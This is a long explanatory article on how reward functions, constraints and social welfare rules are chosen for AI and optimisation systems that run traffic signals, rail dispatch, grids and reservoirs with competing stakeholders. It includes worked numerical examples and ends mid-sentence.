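# Specifying objectives for AI systems that run public infrastructure for people with opposed interests

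## What are these systems, and what does it mean to give one an objective?

Running public infrastructure takes many small, repeated decisions, such as which road at a crossing gets the green light, how much water leaves a reservoir today, and which of two late trains goes first. Software now makes some of these decisions and recommends others to human operators. In either role it needs an objective, meaning a formula it maximises or minimises, together with the limits it must respect. For a traffic signal, the objective might be to minimise the total waiting time of all cars while giving each road at least seven seconds of green.

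The stakeholders of such a service (the people, groups and bodies whose interests it affects) often want incompatible things. At a traffic signal, a bus full of commuters and a pedestrian waiting to cross in front of it can't both go during the next twenty seconds. Whoever writes the signal's formula therefore also decides, knowingly or not, how it treats each of them.

### One traffic signal in symbols

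A traffic-light controller at the crossing of a main road and a side road might make a choice every ten seconds. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here, it includes the queue on each road, which road has the green light, and how long it has had it. The *action* is the choice itself, which here is to keep the current green or switch. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be as simple as an old-fashioned timer that ignores the queues, or it can be a neural network with millions of parameters.

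Some of what happens at the crossing is beyond the controller's reach. Cars arrive when their drivers happen to have set out, and rain makes everybody pull away more slowly. These are *exogenous factors*: they affect the results, but the system's actions do not influence them. (The line depends on the time scale. Over ten years a faster road may well attract more traffic, but over the next ten minutes the arrivals are a given.)

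The *reward* is a number that scores each step. If one car counts as much as another, the reward could be minus the number of cars waiting, so that zero is perfect. Most real goals have several parts, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, a set of standard tests for signal-control software, write the reward as

$$R = -\sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

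where each $\phi_i$ is a cost, such as delay or carbon dioxide emissions, on a common scale, and the weight $w_i$ is the number that says how much this cost counts against the others. Their tests cover vehicles only and leave pedestrians to future work. No choice of weights in that sum, then, will make the lights change sooner for somebody on foot.

*Constraints* are limits that a system must obey even when breaking them would bring gains elsewhere. Traffic signal controllers in the field enforce minimum green times, clearance intervals between one green and the next, and often a fixed order of phases. In simulations by Al Rafi and colleagues, one family of standard American rules prohibited roughly 43% of the possible signal switches.

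That leaves the *time horizon*, the number of steps $T$ over which the rewards add up. Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $x_t$ for the exogenous factors. The general problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,x_t)\right] \quad \text{with } a_t=\pi(s_t),\;\; s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,x_t),\;\; a_t\in A(s_t).$$

The function $f$ describes how the crossing changes from one step to the next, and $A(s_t)$ is the set of actions that the constraints permit. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is an average over all the ways the arrivals and the weather might turn out, weighted by how likely each is. The goal is to find the policy that maximises expected total reward.

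A small calculation shows why the total matters. Suppose three cars are waiting on the main road, which has a green light, and 14 are waiting on the side road. A green light lets four cars through per step, but switching takes up half a step, so only two get through in that step. No new cars arrive. If the controller keeps the main road green for one more step, that road clears and 14 cars are left waiting. If it switches at once, 15 cars are left. A controller that looks only one step ahead should therefore keep the main road green.

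Over four steps the order reverses, and switching at once is better because the long queue starts to move ten seconds earlier. If the controller keeps the green and then switches, the number of waiting cars is 14, 12, 8 and 4, for a total reward of −38. If it switches at once, the number is 15, 11, 7 and 3, for a total of −36. Switching at once leaves the three drivers on the main road still at a red light after forty seconds, but the total doesn't show which drivers waited.

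### Learning a policy, or computing a plan

Operators apply the name "AI" to two rather different ways of getting from an objective to a decision.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error, usually in a simulator because an untrained program's mistakes at a live junction would affect real traffic. The program starts with a poor policy, runs it in simulated traffic, collects the rewards and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher totals. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The designers convey what good traffic control is only through the reward and the constraints.

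Policies trained in a simulator may perform worse on the street because the two differ. Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in one simulated environment and moved them to another, in which they had altered the sensors, the available actions, the behaviour of the traffic or the reward. Performance fell under every kind of mismatch, and fell most when a change of lights took effect only after a countdown of 20 to 60 seconds. Because the environment standing in for the real world was also simulated, they could isolate each cause but could not directly measure how much performance would fall at a real junction.

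In *mathematical optimisation*, a solver receives the current state, the objective and the constraints, and searches for the best plan directly, without trial and error. *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes an example from the company that manages Germany's rail network. The objective is to minimise total delay at customer stops in one area, allowing for each train's priority. The constraints cover running times, the sequence of trains and safe operation. The solver picks each train's track, speed profile and place in the order. It has 60 seconds to find a plan, and the program discards any plan that is not provably within 10% of the best possible one. Plans often cover only about 20 minutes, because too much changes after that. A new run soon starts from a fresh snapshot of the traffic, so the repeated planning amounts to a policy.

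DB InfraGO made this choice partly because the train companies using its tracks have opposed interests, and the law forbids it to discriminate between them. Zieger and Richta argue that a purely learned system would be hard to explain and its solutions hard to prove optimal, so it seemed unsuitable for a body that has to show that it complies with that law. Their tool uses machine learning only to generate hints that speed up the solver.

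The two methods also differ in how easily anyone can change the objective later. With a solver, a new weight takes effect in the next run. A learned policy was trained with the old weights, so changing them usually means more training. Both methods need somebody to write the objective first. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call this task specification, and they warn that designers typically write down a simplified proxy for what they want. They also note that "reward function", "cost function" and "loss function" mean roughly the same thing, except that a system maximises a reward and minimises a cost or loss.

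### Systems that act

Like some traffic signals in Pittsburgh, many in London retime themselves. London has used a program called SCOOT for more than thirty years, and the present system adjusts 4,300 signals every second, according to Transport for London's *London on the move* (2026). SCOOT works to minimise vehicle delay and stops. Its successor, FUSION, takes account of the needs of all road users, according to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership that described the system at its launch. Transport for London aimed to have FUSION at 500 sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year and at 4,350 by the end of 2030/31. If the work is on schedule, most of these signals still run on the older, vehicle-based objective. Kurrant's *TfL launches five-year London on the Move strategy to overhaul traffic management* counts 2,080 signals that adjust their timing for buses, and Traffic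 Technology Today reports plans to cover all 3,500 signals on bus routes.

Newer methods now control traffic signals in a few places. In San Anselmo, California, a controller installed in August 2025 tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians at one busy junction. It simulates the traffic up to ten times a second and applies the allowable signal plan that best serves its aim, which can be either throughput or safety. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports a drop of about 30 percent in time spent at the junction, which is encouraging but comes from a single site.

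Reinforcement learning also runs some traffic signals, though its use there is still mostly research. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic-R1*, used it to train a small language model in a simulator. The model now manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, and average queues are more than 5% shorter. Simulated gains tend to look larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11–32% less delay than with a well-tuned conventional controller at one simulated intersection, though delay and queue length are different measures. The same study lists simplified signal timings, too little testing under changing demand, and slow training as the remaining obstacles to deploying most such work.

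One example comes from power grids, where generation has to match consumption at every moment. The Swiss operator, Swissgrid, buys "control energy" to close any gap. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes how a tool that used to recommend these purchases became an autopilot between January and May 2025. It predicts the gap, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff regularly check the results. When the tool only made recommendations, control-room staff hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Few people object to cheaper control energy, which may be part of why Swissgrid could let the tool make this decision.

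In South Korea, software also runs the Hwaseong water treatment plant of the state utility, K-water. It computes control values from sensor data and switches the pumps on and off, as K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* explains. All eight processes there run autonomously, from chlorine injection to filter scheduling, and K-water is extending the system to more than 40 other sites, according to Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. For dams, by contrast, K-water uses a virtual copy to support decisions, according to The Korea Times' *K-water showcases AI-powered hydro management tech at MWC 2026* (2026).

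### Systems that advise

In Boston, Google's Project Green Light models traffic from Google Maps data and proposes new signal timings, which city engineers then put in place. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that engineers had done this at 114 intersections, and that delay fell by an average of 13.5% in the second phase. Vancouver began a pilot on stricter terms in July 2026. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that Google's proposals there are "advisory only" and that the company has no connection to the city's signals. The stated aims are fewer stops, less idling and lower emissions. These all concern vehicles, so the engineer who reviews a proposal has to account for anything else the junction is for.

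The German rail tool also advises. The dispatcher accepts or rejects each recommendation and, for now, telephones the signaller. By November 2025 it was active in four regions, and the federal regulator checks it for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's own trains, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025). Deutsche Bahn also has a second dispatching tool. The first tool's objective is punctuality across the network and the second's is the punctuality of passengers, according to Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024). These objectives can conflict. Holding three nearly empty trains for one crowded late one worsens punctuality for the average train but improves it for the average passenger. On suburban lines, dispatchers can watch a recommendation's likely effects in fast-forward before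 they decide, according to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*.

Grid operators are more cautious about letting software reroute power than Swissgrid is about letting it buy power. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) presents software that recommends switching actions to relieve congestion on grid operator TenneT's network. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) counts this software among the first AI tools in grid control rooms and finds that these tools still only assist human operators. NESO, Britain's system operator, likewise found that such optimisers were used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. The European project AI4REALNET (2026) is developing reinforcement learning for control rooms in power, rail and air traffic, on the premise that humans remain accountable.

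The opposed interests are easiest to see in reservoirs. Lake Mendocino in California has to store water for dry months and keep room to catch floods. Water News Network's *New Report Confirms Benefits of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations at Lake Mendocino* (2021) lists a third purpose, better conditions for salmon downstream. The local water agency runs streamflow forecasts through a decision-support tool at least once a day in winter and spring and recommends releases to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, whose operators decide. A new operating manual, in force since October 2025, lets them hold water in space that the old rules reserved for floods if the forecast permits. In the first year this raised storage by 20%, according to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*.

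### A dam with three release plans

A simpler example than Lake Mendocino is an invented dam with one operator and three groups of stakeholders. Farmers irrigate from the reservoir in summer and want it full. Residents of a town below the dam fear floods and want empty space in the reservoir before a storm. A fishery further downstream needs a steady flow that neither surges nor drops to a trickle.

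The operator has three release plans for the season:

- Plan A keeps the dam full.
- Plan B is balanced and holds the water at a middle level.
- Plan C draws the dam down.

Each plan is a policy because it specifies how much water to release for every water level and date, rather than listing fixed amounts. The state is the water level and the date, the action is the day's release, and the horizon is one season. The constraints include the highest safe water level and the capacity of the outlets.

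Rainfall is the exogenous factor, which the operator can forecast, with some error, but cannot change. The same plan can turn out very differently in a wet year and a dry one. A full reservoir has little room for water from a storm, and a low one may not refill before the farmers need the water.

Only the reward $r$ is still missing. The farmers, the town and the fishery could agree on the rainfall records and on how water moves through the valley, and still each write down a different formula for $r$. A solver would return the plan that scores best on whichever formula it was given.

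## How is a public purpose turned into a formula?

The three groups at the dam could each write a formula because each knew what it wanted from the water. The stated purpose of a city's traffic signals is usually vaguer, such as "keep the city moving". Drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians can all agree with that, mainly because it doesn't specify who or what should move.

To turn a public purpose into an objective, someone has to choose what to measure, whom to count, over which area and period, and in what unit. They also have to decide whether each concern becomes a weighted term or a constraint. Each choice replaces part of the purpose with something a sensor can measure or a simulator can compute every few seconds. The result is a *proxy objective*, the measurable stand-in that the system optimises.

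### From travel time to queues

If "moving" means that people get where they are going quickly, the obvious thing to measure is travel time. It makes a poor reward, though. A controller that acts every ten seconds needs a score about as often, and a trip's travel time is complete only when the trip is. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, add that travel time also depends on things the lights don't control, such as how fast a car goes on an open road. They use the total queue instead:

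$$R_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_{t,j}$$

where $q_{t,j}$ is the number of cars queuing in lane $j$ at time $t$, and $M$ is the number of lanes.

This proxy comes with a proof. Each second that a car stands in a queue adds one to the queue count and one second to that car's delay, so adding up the queues over time gives the same number as adding up the delays over cars. If $N$ cars pass through in $\tau$ seconds and the average total queue is $\bar q$, the average travel time is

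$$\bar T = \frac{\tau\,\bar q}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

where $l$ is the length of the road and $\mu$ is the speed of a car with nothing in its way. With 100 cars in ten minutes and an average queue of five, each car loses 30 seconds on average. The signal can't change the second term, so the policy with the shortest average queue also has the shortest average travel time.

The proof assumes that every car is either standing still or driving at full speed, so it doesn't account for cars that crawl, which lose time without ever joining the queue. Neither the average nor the total shows which drivers waited.

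Other measures sound equally faithful to the purpose but work much less well. Zheng and colleagues trained the same program on different rewards in simulated, perfectly even traffic. The average travel time was 31.66 seconds with the queue as the reward, 33.21 with the number of vehicles, and 105.57 with delay. Delay sounds closest to what the city wants, but even combining it with the queue gave 40.02 seconds, worse than the queue alone. They also found that small changes in the weights of a combined reward could change the results dramatically, and that there was no principled way to choose those weights.

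### Vehicles or people

All of these rewards count vehicles, and signals on the street are mostly timed for vehicles too. In the United States, engineers have traditionally timed signals to minimise motor-vehicle delay, with "minimal attention" to people walking or cycling, according to the National Academies' *Traffic Signal Control Strategies for Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022). This is partly because the usual timing software doesn't calculate pedestrian delay, as Kittelson's *Signal timing for pedestrians and bicyclists highlights from NCHRP Research Report 969* explains, so an engineer who wanted to reduce it would have no measure of it to work from.

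The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Suppose a traffic signal must hold either ten cars with one person in each or one bus with 40 people for 15 seconds. If the formula minimizes total delay to vehicles, the signal holds the bus, but if it minimizes total delay to people, the signal holds the cars.

| Delay caused | Hold the cars | Hold the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Counting vehicles | 150 vehicle-seconds | 15 vehicle-seconds |
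| Counting people | 150 person-seconds | 600 person-seconds |

When a bus and ten cars, each carrying only a driver, approach a junction from conflicting directions, a signal controller that minimises vehicle delay holds the bus. One that minimises people's delay holds the cars, unless the bus has fewer than ten people on board, as it might late at night. The second controller therefore needs a measurement of how many people are on each bus. If it is instead programmed with a fixed figure of 40 passengers per bus, it will sometimes stop ten drivers for an empty bus.

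Some methods do account for how many people each vehicle carries. *Max-pressure* control gives a green light to the movements with the most traffic waiting, relative to the traffic already on the roads they lead into. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a version that multiplies each queue-based weight by the average number of people per vehicle in that queue. In simulation, bus journeys became significantly faster and passengers as a whole gained in most scenarios, while private vehicles lost only slightly.

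People on foot need a term of their own. Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, reviewed 44 papers on reinforcement learning for groups of signals and found only two that counted anybody outside private vehicles in the reward. Their own reward is

$$r_t = -\left(w_{veh}\sum_{i=1}^{m} N^{veh}_{i,t} + w_{ped}\sum_{j=1}^{n} N^{ped}_{j,t}\right)$$

where $N^{veh}_{i,t}$ is the number of people in delayed vehicle $i$, bus passengers included, and $N^{ped}_{j,t}$ is the number of people waiting to cross at intersection $j$. Both weights are 1, so every traveller counts the same. That still tends to favour the larger group. Some other controllers kept pedestrians waiting for less time, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because people in vehicles heavily outnumbered people on foot in their simulation.

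### Why long cycles favour cars

A signal's *cycle* is the time from the start of one green to the start of the next for the same traffic. Each change of lights wastes a few seconds. Longer cycles mean fewer changes per hour, so more cars get through.

Engineers often calculate the cycle with a formula that goes back to Webster's work on signal delay:

$$C = \frac{K\,t_L}{1 - V_c\,h/3600}$$

Here $K$ is the number of phases, $t_L$ is the time lost in each, $h$ is the gap in seconds between cars leaving a queue, and $V_c$ is the sum of the hourly traffic in each phase's busiest lane. With two phases, five lost seconds in each and a two-second gap, 1,500 cars an hour require a 60-second cycle. At 1,650 cars an hour, the cycle doubles to 120 seconds. Drivers need the longer cycle because a 60-second cycle would let only 1,500 cars through an hour, and the queue would grow by 150 cars every hour.

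For pedestrians, the longer cycle mostly means a longer wait. If the walk signal stays at ten seconds whatever the cycle length $C$, a person who arrives at a random moment waits $(C-10)^2/2C$ seconds on average, which is 21 seconds with the short cycle and 50 with the long one. The calculation that set the cycle length did not include pedestrians, and a 10% rise in car traffic more than doubled their average wait.

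*How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking* (Levinson, 2018) describes two more habits of signal design that favour cars over pedestrians. Sensors detect cars automatically and can extend their green light, while a pedestrian has to press a button and may wait a whole cycle after arriving a second too late. Ten people at the button get no more time than one. Engineers also coordinate signals into "green waves" for cars moving at, say, 40 km/h, which makes people walking between the same signals more likely to meet red lights. Levinson argues that engineers got the job of timing signals because it involves maths, but that it also involves values and so belongs in public policy.

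In a simulation of one Melbourne corridor, Zhang and colleagues found that the average pedestrian wait was 317 seconds with signals timed by Webster's formula and 77 seconds with their own controller. Counting pedestrians accounts for only part of that difference, because the new controller also reacted to traffic, while the Webster timings were fixed. Average vehicle delay fell too, from 166 seconds to 98.

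### Where the counting starts and stops

Surtrac, which times traffic signals in Pittsburgh, went into service at nine intersections in June 2012. Each intersection computes its own schedule, and the best schedule is the one with the least total delay for the vehicles passing through (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control*). Each intersection also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic heading their way, because a schedule based only on its own approaches could clear a queue into a street that was already full. The same problem remains at the edge of the controlled area, where a queue beyond the last sensor isn't counted in the objective, however long it gets.

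The period is harder to see in the formula. Most learned controllers use a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step into the future. If the controller acts every ten seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a car waiting ten minutes from now counts about 55% as much as one waiting now. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, it counts about 5% as much.

Sometimes more hangs on that number. The basic reward in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) is the drop in accumulated waiting from one decision to the next:

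$$R_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(W^i_{t+1} - W^i_t\right)$$

where $W^i_t$ is the waiting time built up so far by all the cars now approaching intersection $i$. Without a discount, nearly everything cancels when these rewards are added up, and only the first and last values of $W$ remain. A controller could let queues build up for most of an hour and still get a perfect total by clearing them at the end. With $\gamma$ below 1, as in that design, an early rise in waiting costs more than the later fall earns back, so the middle of the hour counts after all.

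### The total queue or the longest one

A reward also has to turn many queues into one number. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, simulate a road with three signals, where each queue holds at most eight cars. Their reward depends only on the longest queue:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\max_i y_i}{8}$$

where $y_i$ is the number of cars in queue $i$. The two penalties rank the same situations differently:

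| Cars in the three queues | Penalty on the total | Reward from the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 4 | −12 | 0.5 |
| 4, 0, 0 | −4 | 0.5 |

One full queue is better than three half-full ones under a penalty on the total queue length, because fewer cars are waiting, but worse under a penalty on the longest queue. The second ranking makes practical sense because a full queue leaves no room for cars from the signal behind it, even when they have a green light. The drawback of penalizing the longest queue appears in the last two rows, where eight extra waiting cars make no difference to the reward.

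Neither penalty does much for a single driver on a side road, because one car adds little to the total and is almost never the longest queue. To protect that driver, the reward has to include how long people have waited. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds the cumulative waiting time in each lane, multiplied by 0.2, so that five seconds of waiting weigh as much as one more queued car. This term is meant to stop a few vehicles from waiting indefinitely. The study drops it for a simulated network modelled on Monaco, where streets differ so much in length and capacity that the term made the reward too erratic for stable training. That technical change removed the protection for drivers on minor roads, although nobody had decided that they mattered less.

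### Weights and constraints

Once an objective has several terms, their units have to meet somewhere. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) combines waiting time $w$ in seconds, speed $v$ in metres per second and fuel $f$ in millilitres:

$$r = -0.7\min\left(\frac{w}{200},1\right) + 0.2\min\left(\frac{v}{20},1\right) - 0.1\min\left(\frac{f}{100},1\right)$$

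The priorities in this formula depend as much on the divisors as on the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One second of waiting counts as much as 3.5 millilitres of fuel. The paper's text gives the divisor for fuel as 50 instead of 100, which would reduce that to 1.75 millilitres even though the weight on fuel is still 0.1. The caps also matter, because waiting beyond 200 seconds has no further effect on the result.

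Suppose a constraint instead limits every pedestrian's wait to 60 seconds. No gain for drivers can then justify a wait of 70 seconds, but the controller also gets no credit for cutting a wait from 60 seconds to 20. Constraints therefore suit requirements that the responsible people refuse to trade away, such as never giving a green light to two streams of traffic that would collide. They can be crude where amounts matter. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* describes a max-pressure method for bus lanes that, whenever a bus is waiting, allows only signal settings that serve it. An empty bus triggers this rule just as a full one does.

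The version of Surtrac that Xie and colleagues describe uses both forms. Vehicles are in the objective, while pedestrians enter mainly through a constraint. When somebody presses the button, the system replaces the minimum green with a walk time that is typically at least 20 seconds longer. At one intersection, the system recorded about 1,800 vehicles and ten button calls an hour, and Xie and colleagues conclude that vehicles deserve high priority there if the aim is to reduce people's delay. That is probably right with numbers so far apart, but the number of calls doesn't show how many people are waiting because, as they note, many pedestrians arrive after somebody else has pressed the button.

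### One policy for drivers and pedestrians

In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious attempt to put both groups into one objective. They trained a single policy to run eight signals along 750 metres of road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. One signal controls an intersection and the other seven control pedestrian crossings between intersections.

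Their reward starts from the number of people or vehicles waiting, $N$, multiplied by the longest wait among them, $W$. At the intersection, with $|D|$ incoming directions, this gives

$$Q_{veh} = \frac{N_{veh}W_{veh}}{8|D|}, \qquad Q_{ped} = \frac{N_{ped}W_{ped}}{10|D|}.$$

The seven crossings get similar scores, which the formula merges into one for vehicles and one for pedestrians by taking the square root of the sum of squares. The reward is then

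$$R = -\left(e^{Q^{int}_{veh}} + e^{Q^{int}_{ped}} + e^{Q^{mb}_{veh}} + e^{Q^{mb}_{ped}}\right)$$

where *int* stands for the intersection and *mb* for the mid-block crossings. The exponential makes long waits disproportionately expensive, to reflect how frustration grows. Safety is a constraint: the policy can choose only among combinations of lights that don't conflict, and a yellow phase follows every green automatically.

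The 8 and the 10 in the last formula act as implicit weights, which Poudel and colleagues chose by experiment. Eight vehicles at a four-way intersection, the first of which has waited 20 seconds, have a $Q$ of 5 and reduce the reward by 148 points. Eight pedestrians who have waited just as long have a $Q$ of 4 and reduce it by 55. At a mid-block crossing on a two-way road, the divisors are 16 for vehicles and 10 for pedestrians, so the pedestrians there incur the larger penalty. For numerical stability, the reward cannot fall below −100,000. Ten vehicles at the intersection with a longest wait of 37 seconds reach that limit, and further waiting by anyone adds no penalty.

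The demand data came from Wi-Fi logs from September 2021, which showed how people moved between campus buildings, and four videos of vehicle traffic, 21 minutes in total. Scaled to an hour, the data gave 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles. The team left out Wi-Fi users who appeared on fewer than three days a month, so the demand figures exclude occasional visitors. During training, the team multiplied the traffic by a random factor between 1 and 2.25.

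The baseline for the headline results is a set of fixed timings: 90-second greens at the intersection, and a 62-second cycle at the crossings with 16 seconds for pedestrians. The road's real crossings have no signals, so the team also simulated that arrangement. Average waits in seconds were:

| | Fixed signals | No signals at crossings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per vehicle, recorded demand | 31.3 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
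| Per pedestrian, recorded demand | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Per vehicle, double demand | 42.6 | 25.9 | 20.5 |
| Per pedestrian, double demand | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The learned policy saved the most time, 52% per vehicle and 67% per pedestrian, when compared with fixed signals at double the recorded demand. Both groups gained, so their interests were less opposed than they look, at least relative to those signal timings. At the recorded demand, the policy saved no time over the current crossings, which have no signals, but it was safer. Drivers and pedestrians at the current crossings came into conflict over the right of way, more often as traffic grew, while the policy produced no conflicts.

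A follow-up on the same road shows how much the shape of a reward can matter. In *DeCoR*, Poudel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the crossings fixed and trained the controller with and without the exponential in its reward. Adding the exponential cut total waiting by 54.6% for vehicles and 15.1% for pedestrians. The full system, with a new layout of four crossings instead of seven, cut average waits by 65% per vehicle and 79% per pedestrian compared with fixed signals.

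All of these numbers come from a simulator, and some of its assumptions are generous. The pedestrians in the 2025 study move at 2.78 metres per second, a jogging pace, while the fixed signals allow for people walking at about 1.07 metres per second. A jogger crosses the 32-foot road in under four seconds and a walker needs nine, so the simulator can't show whether the policy's quick changes would leave slower people in the road. The policy changed the lights more than five times as often as the fixed timings did. Poudel and colleagues warn that this could increase energy use through more stopping and starting, which their reward doesn't count.

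The controller in *DeCoR* also receives accurate positions for every relevant vehicle and pedestrian, whereas real cameras miss people and lose track of them behind trucks. Nobody in the simulation crosses on red. Both studies cover one campus road, with about eleven pedestrians for every vehicle, and the same formula could balance the two groups' interests very differently on a street where drivers outnumber pedestrians.

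## How can opposed interests be combined in one objective?

The campus reward added penalties for people in vehicles to penalties for people on foot, but addition is only one way to combine opposed interests. A *social welfare function* is a formula that turns the results for each stakeholder into one score. Two such functions can give different policies the highest score, even when the results for each stakeholder are the same.

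The invented dam shows how. Suppose that the farmers, the town and the fishery each score the three release plans from 0 to 100, averaged over many wet and dry years:

| Plan | Farmers | Town | Fishery | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | 90 | 20 | 45 | 155 | 81,000 | 20 |
| B (balanced) | 65 | 50 | 38 | 153 | 123,500 | 38 |
| C (drawn down) | 45 | 48 | 44 | 137 | 95,040 | 44 |

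Plan A has the highest sum, B has the highest product, and C leaves its worst-off party better off than A or B does. All three plans are *Pareto-efficient*, which means that no other available plan is better for someone and worse for nobody. Which plan is chosen therefore depends on the rule, and who should pick the rule can't be determined from these calculations.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum scores each plan as

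$$W = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the average score of party $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The best argument for it is that the exchange rate between parties is explicit. It also suits ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs rewards that add up over time.

The main weakness of the sum is that it ignores who gets what. One more point for the farmers, who have 90, counts as much as one more for the town, which has 20. The result can also depend on very small differences in the weights, as Zheng and colleagues found with traffic signals. If the town has weight $w$ and the others have weight 1, plan A scores $135 + 20w$ and plan B scores $103 + 50w$. The two are equal at $w = 32/30$, so raising the town's weight from 1 to about 1.07 changes the choice from A to B, and it's hard to imagine a measurement precise enough to detect that difference.

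Some Pareto-efficient options lose under every set of weights. Suppose two parties can get (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, these options score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Either $10w$ or $10(1-w)$ is always at least 5, so (4, 4) never wins, although it is the only option that gives both parties something. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that a learning program with 11 different weight settings failed to find such options, while a method that tracks all Pareto-efficient options found most of them.

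The objection is weaker if the operator is allowed to choose at random. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party 5 on average, which is more than either gets from (4, 4). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) makes this point about mixtures in general, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-efficient policy if policies can be random.

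But weights that make one policy optimal can make other policies optimal too. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 10, and so does giving everything to the same party every time. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, one that gives two parties 1 and 4, and another that gives them 3 and 1. The product of the parties' average results is highest when a policy takes the first action 58% of the time. The corresponding weights are about 0.55 and 0.36, and with them both actions score exactly 2, so every mixture of the two ties, including always taking the first action.

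### Limits and strict rankings

An operator who doesn't want to set an exchange rate can turn all the interests but one into constraints:

$$\max u_1 \quad \text{subject to } u_i \ge c_i \text{ for every other party } i.$$

Guaranteed minimums suit legal duties, and each party can check whether it got its minimum. If the operator maximises the farmers' score while guaranteeing the town 45 points and the fishery 35, it chooses plan B. Raising the fishery's minimum to 40 changes the choice to plan C, which gives the fishery six more points and the farmers 20 fewer. The minimums therefore still imply an exchange rate between the parties' interests, but it is no longer stated openly. If the town's minimum also rises to 50, no plan meets all the minimums.

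A *strict ranking* of goals, also called a lexicographic order, prefers one plan to another if

$$u_1 > u_1', \quad \text{or } u_1 = u_1' \text{ and } u_2 > u_2',$$

and so on down the list. Its best argument is that some goals really do come before others. No harvest justifies a serious risk that the dam will fail. The weakness is that a lower goal matters only when there is an exact tie above it. If the fishery ranks first and the town second, the rule prefers A to C because the fishery gets 45 instead of 44, and that one point costs the town 28.

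Designers can relax a strict ranking of goals by treating the top goal as satisfied once it passes a threshold, then maximising the next one. This may fail when outcomes are partly random. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this method on a small problem in which the second goal was to save time. The program compared actions by their average results and settled on a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that the policy its designers wanted was better on at least one goal and worse on neither.

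### The worst-off party and the product of gains

The worst-off rule, or max-min rule, looks only at the lowest score:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_i u_i(\pi).$$

The rule of favoring the worst-off party draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that the least well-off have priority. The best argument for it is that under any other plan, some party would do worse than the worst-off party does under the chosen one. Its weakness is that it ignores everyone else. Moving from B to C raises the fishery's score by six points but lowers the farmers' by 20 and the town's by two, and the rule would still choose C if the farmers scored 100 under B.

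The *Nash welfare* rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains:

$$\max_{\pi} \prod_i u_i(\pi), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \max_{\pi} \sum_i \log u_i(\pi).$$

This amounts to comparing percentages. In a move from B to A, the farmers gain 38% and the fishery 18%, but the town loses 60%, for a total of about −3%. A move from B to C totals −19%. The best argument for the rule is that its choice doesn't depend on the units each party uses. If the town scored plans out of 200 instead of 100, the sum would switch from A to B. If the fishery did so, the worst-off rule would switch from C to B. Either change doubles every product, so their ranking stays the same.

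The result does depend on where each party's zero lies. Suppose the fishery would get 35 points even if nobody operated the dam. Its gains above that level are 10, 3 and 9, so the products become 18,000, 9,750 and 19,440, and the rule selects C. In a negotiation, zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. The operator of a public service has to choose an equivalent, and the existing policy is only one option.

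The sum, the product and the worst-off rule belong to one family, which Kim and colleagues use in their experiments:

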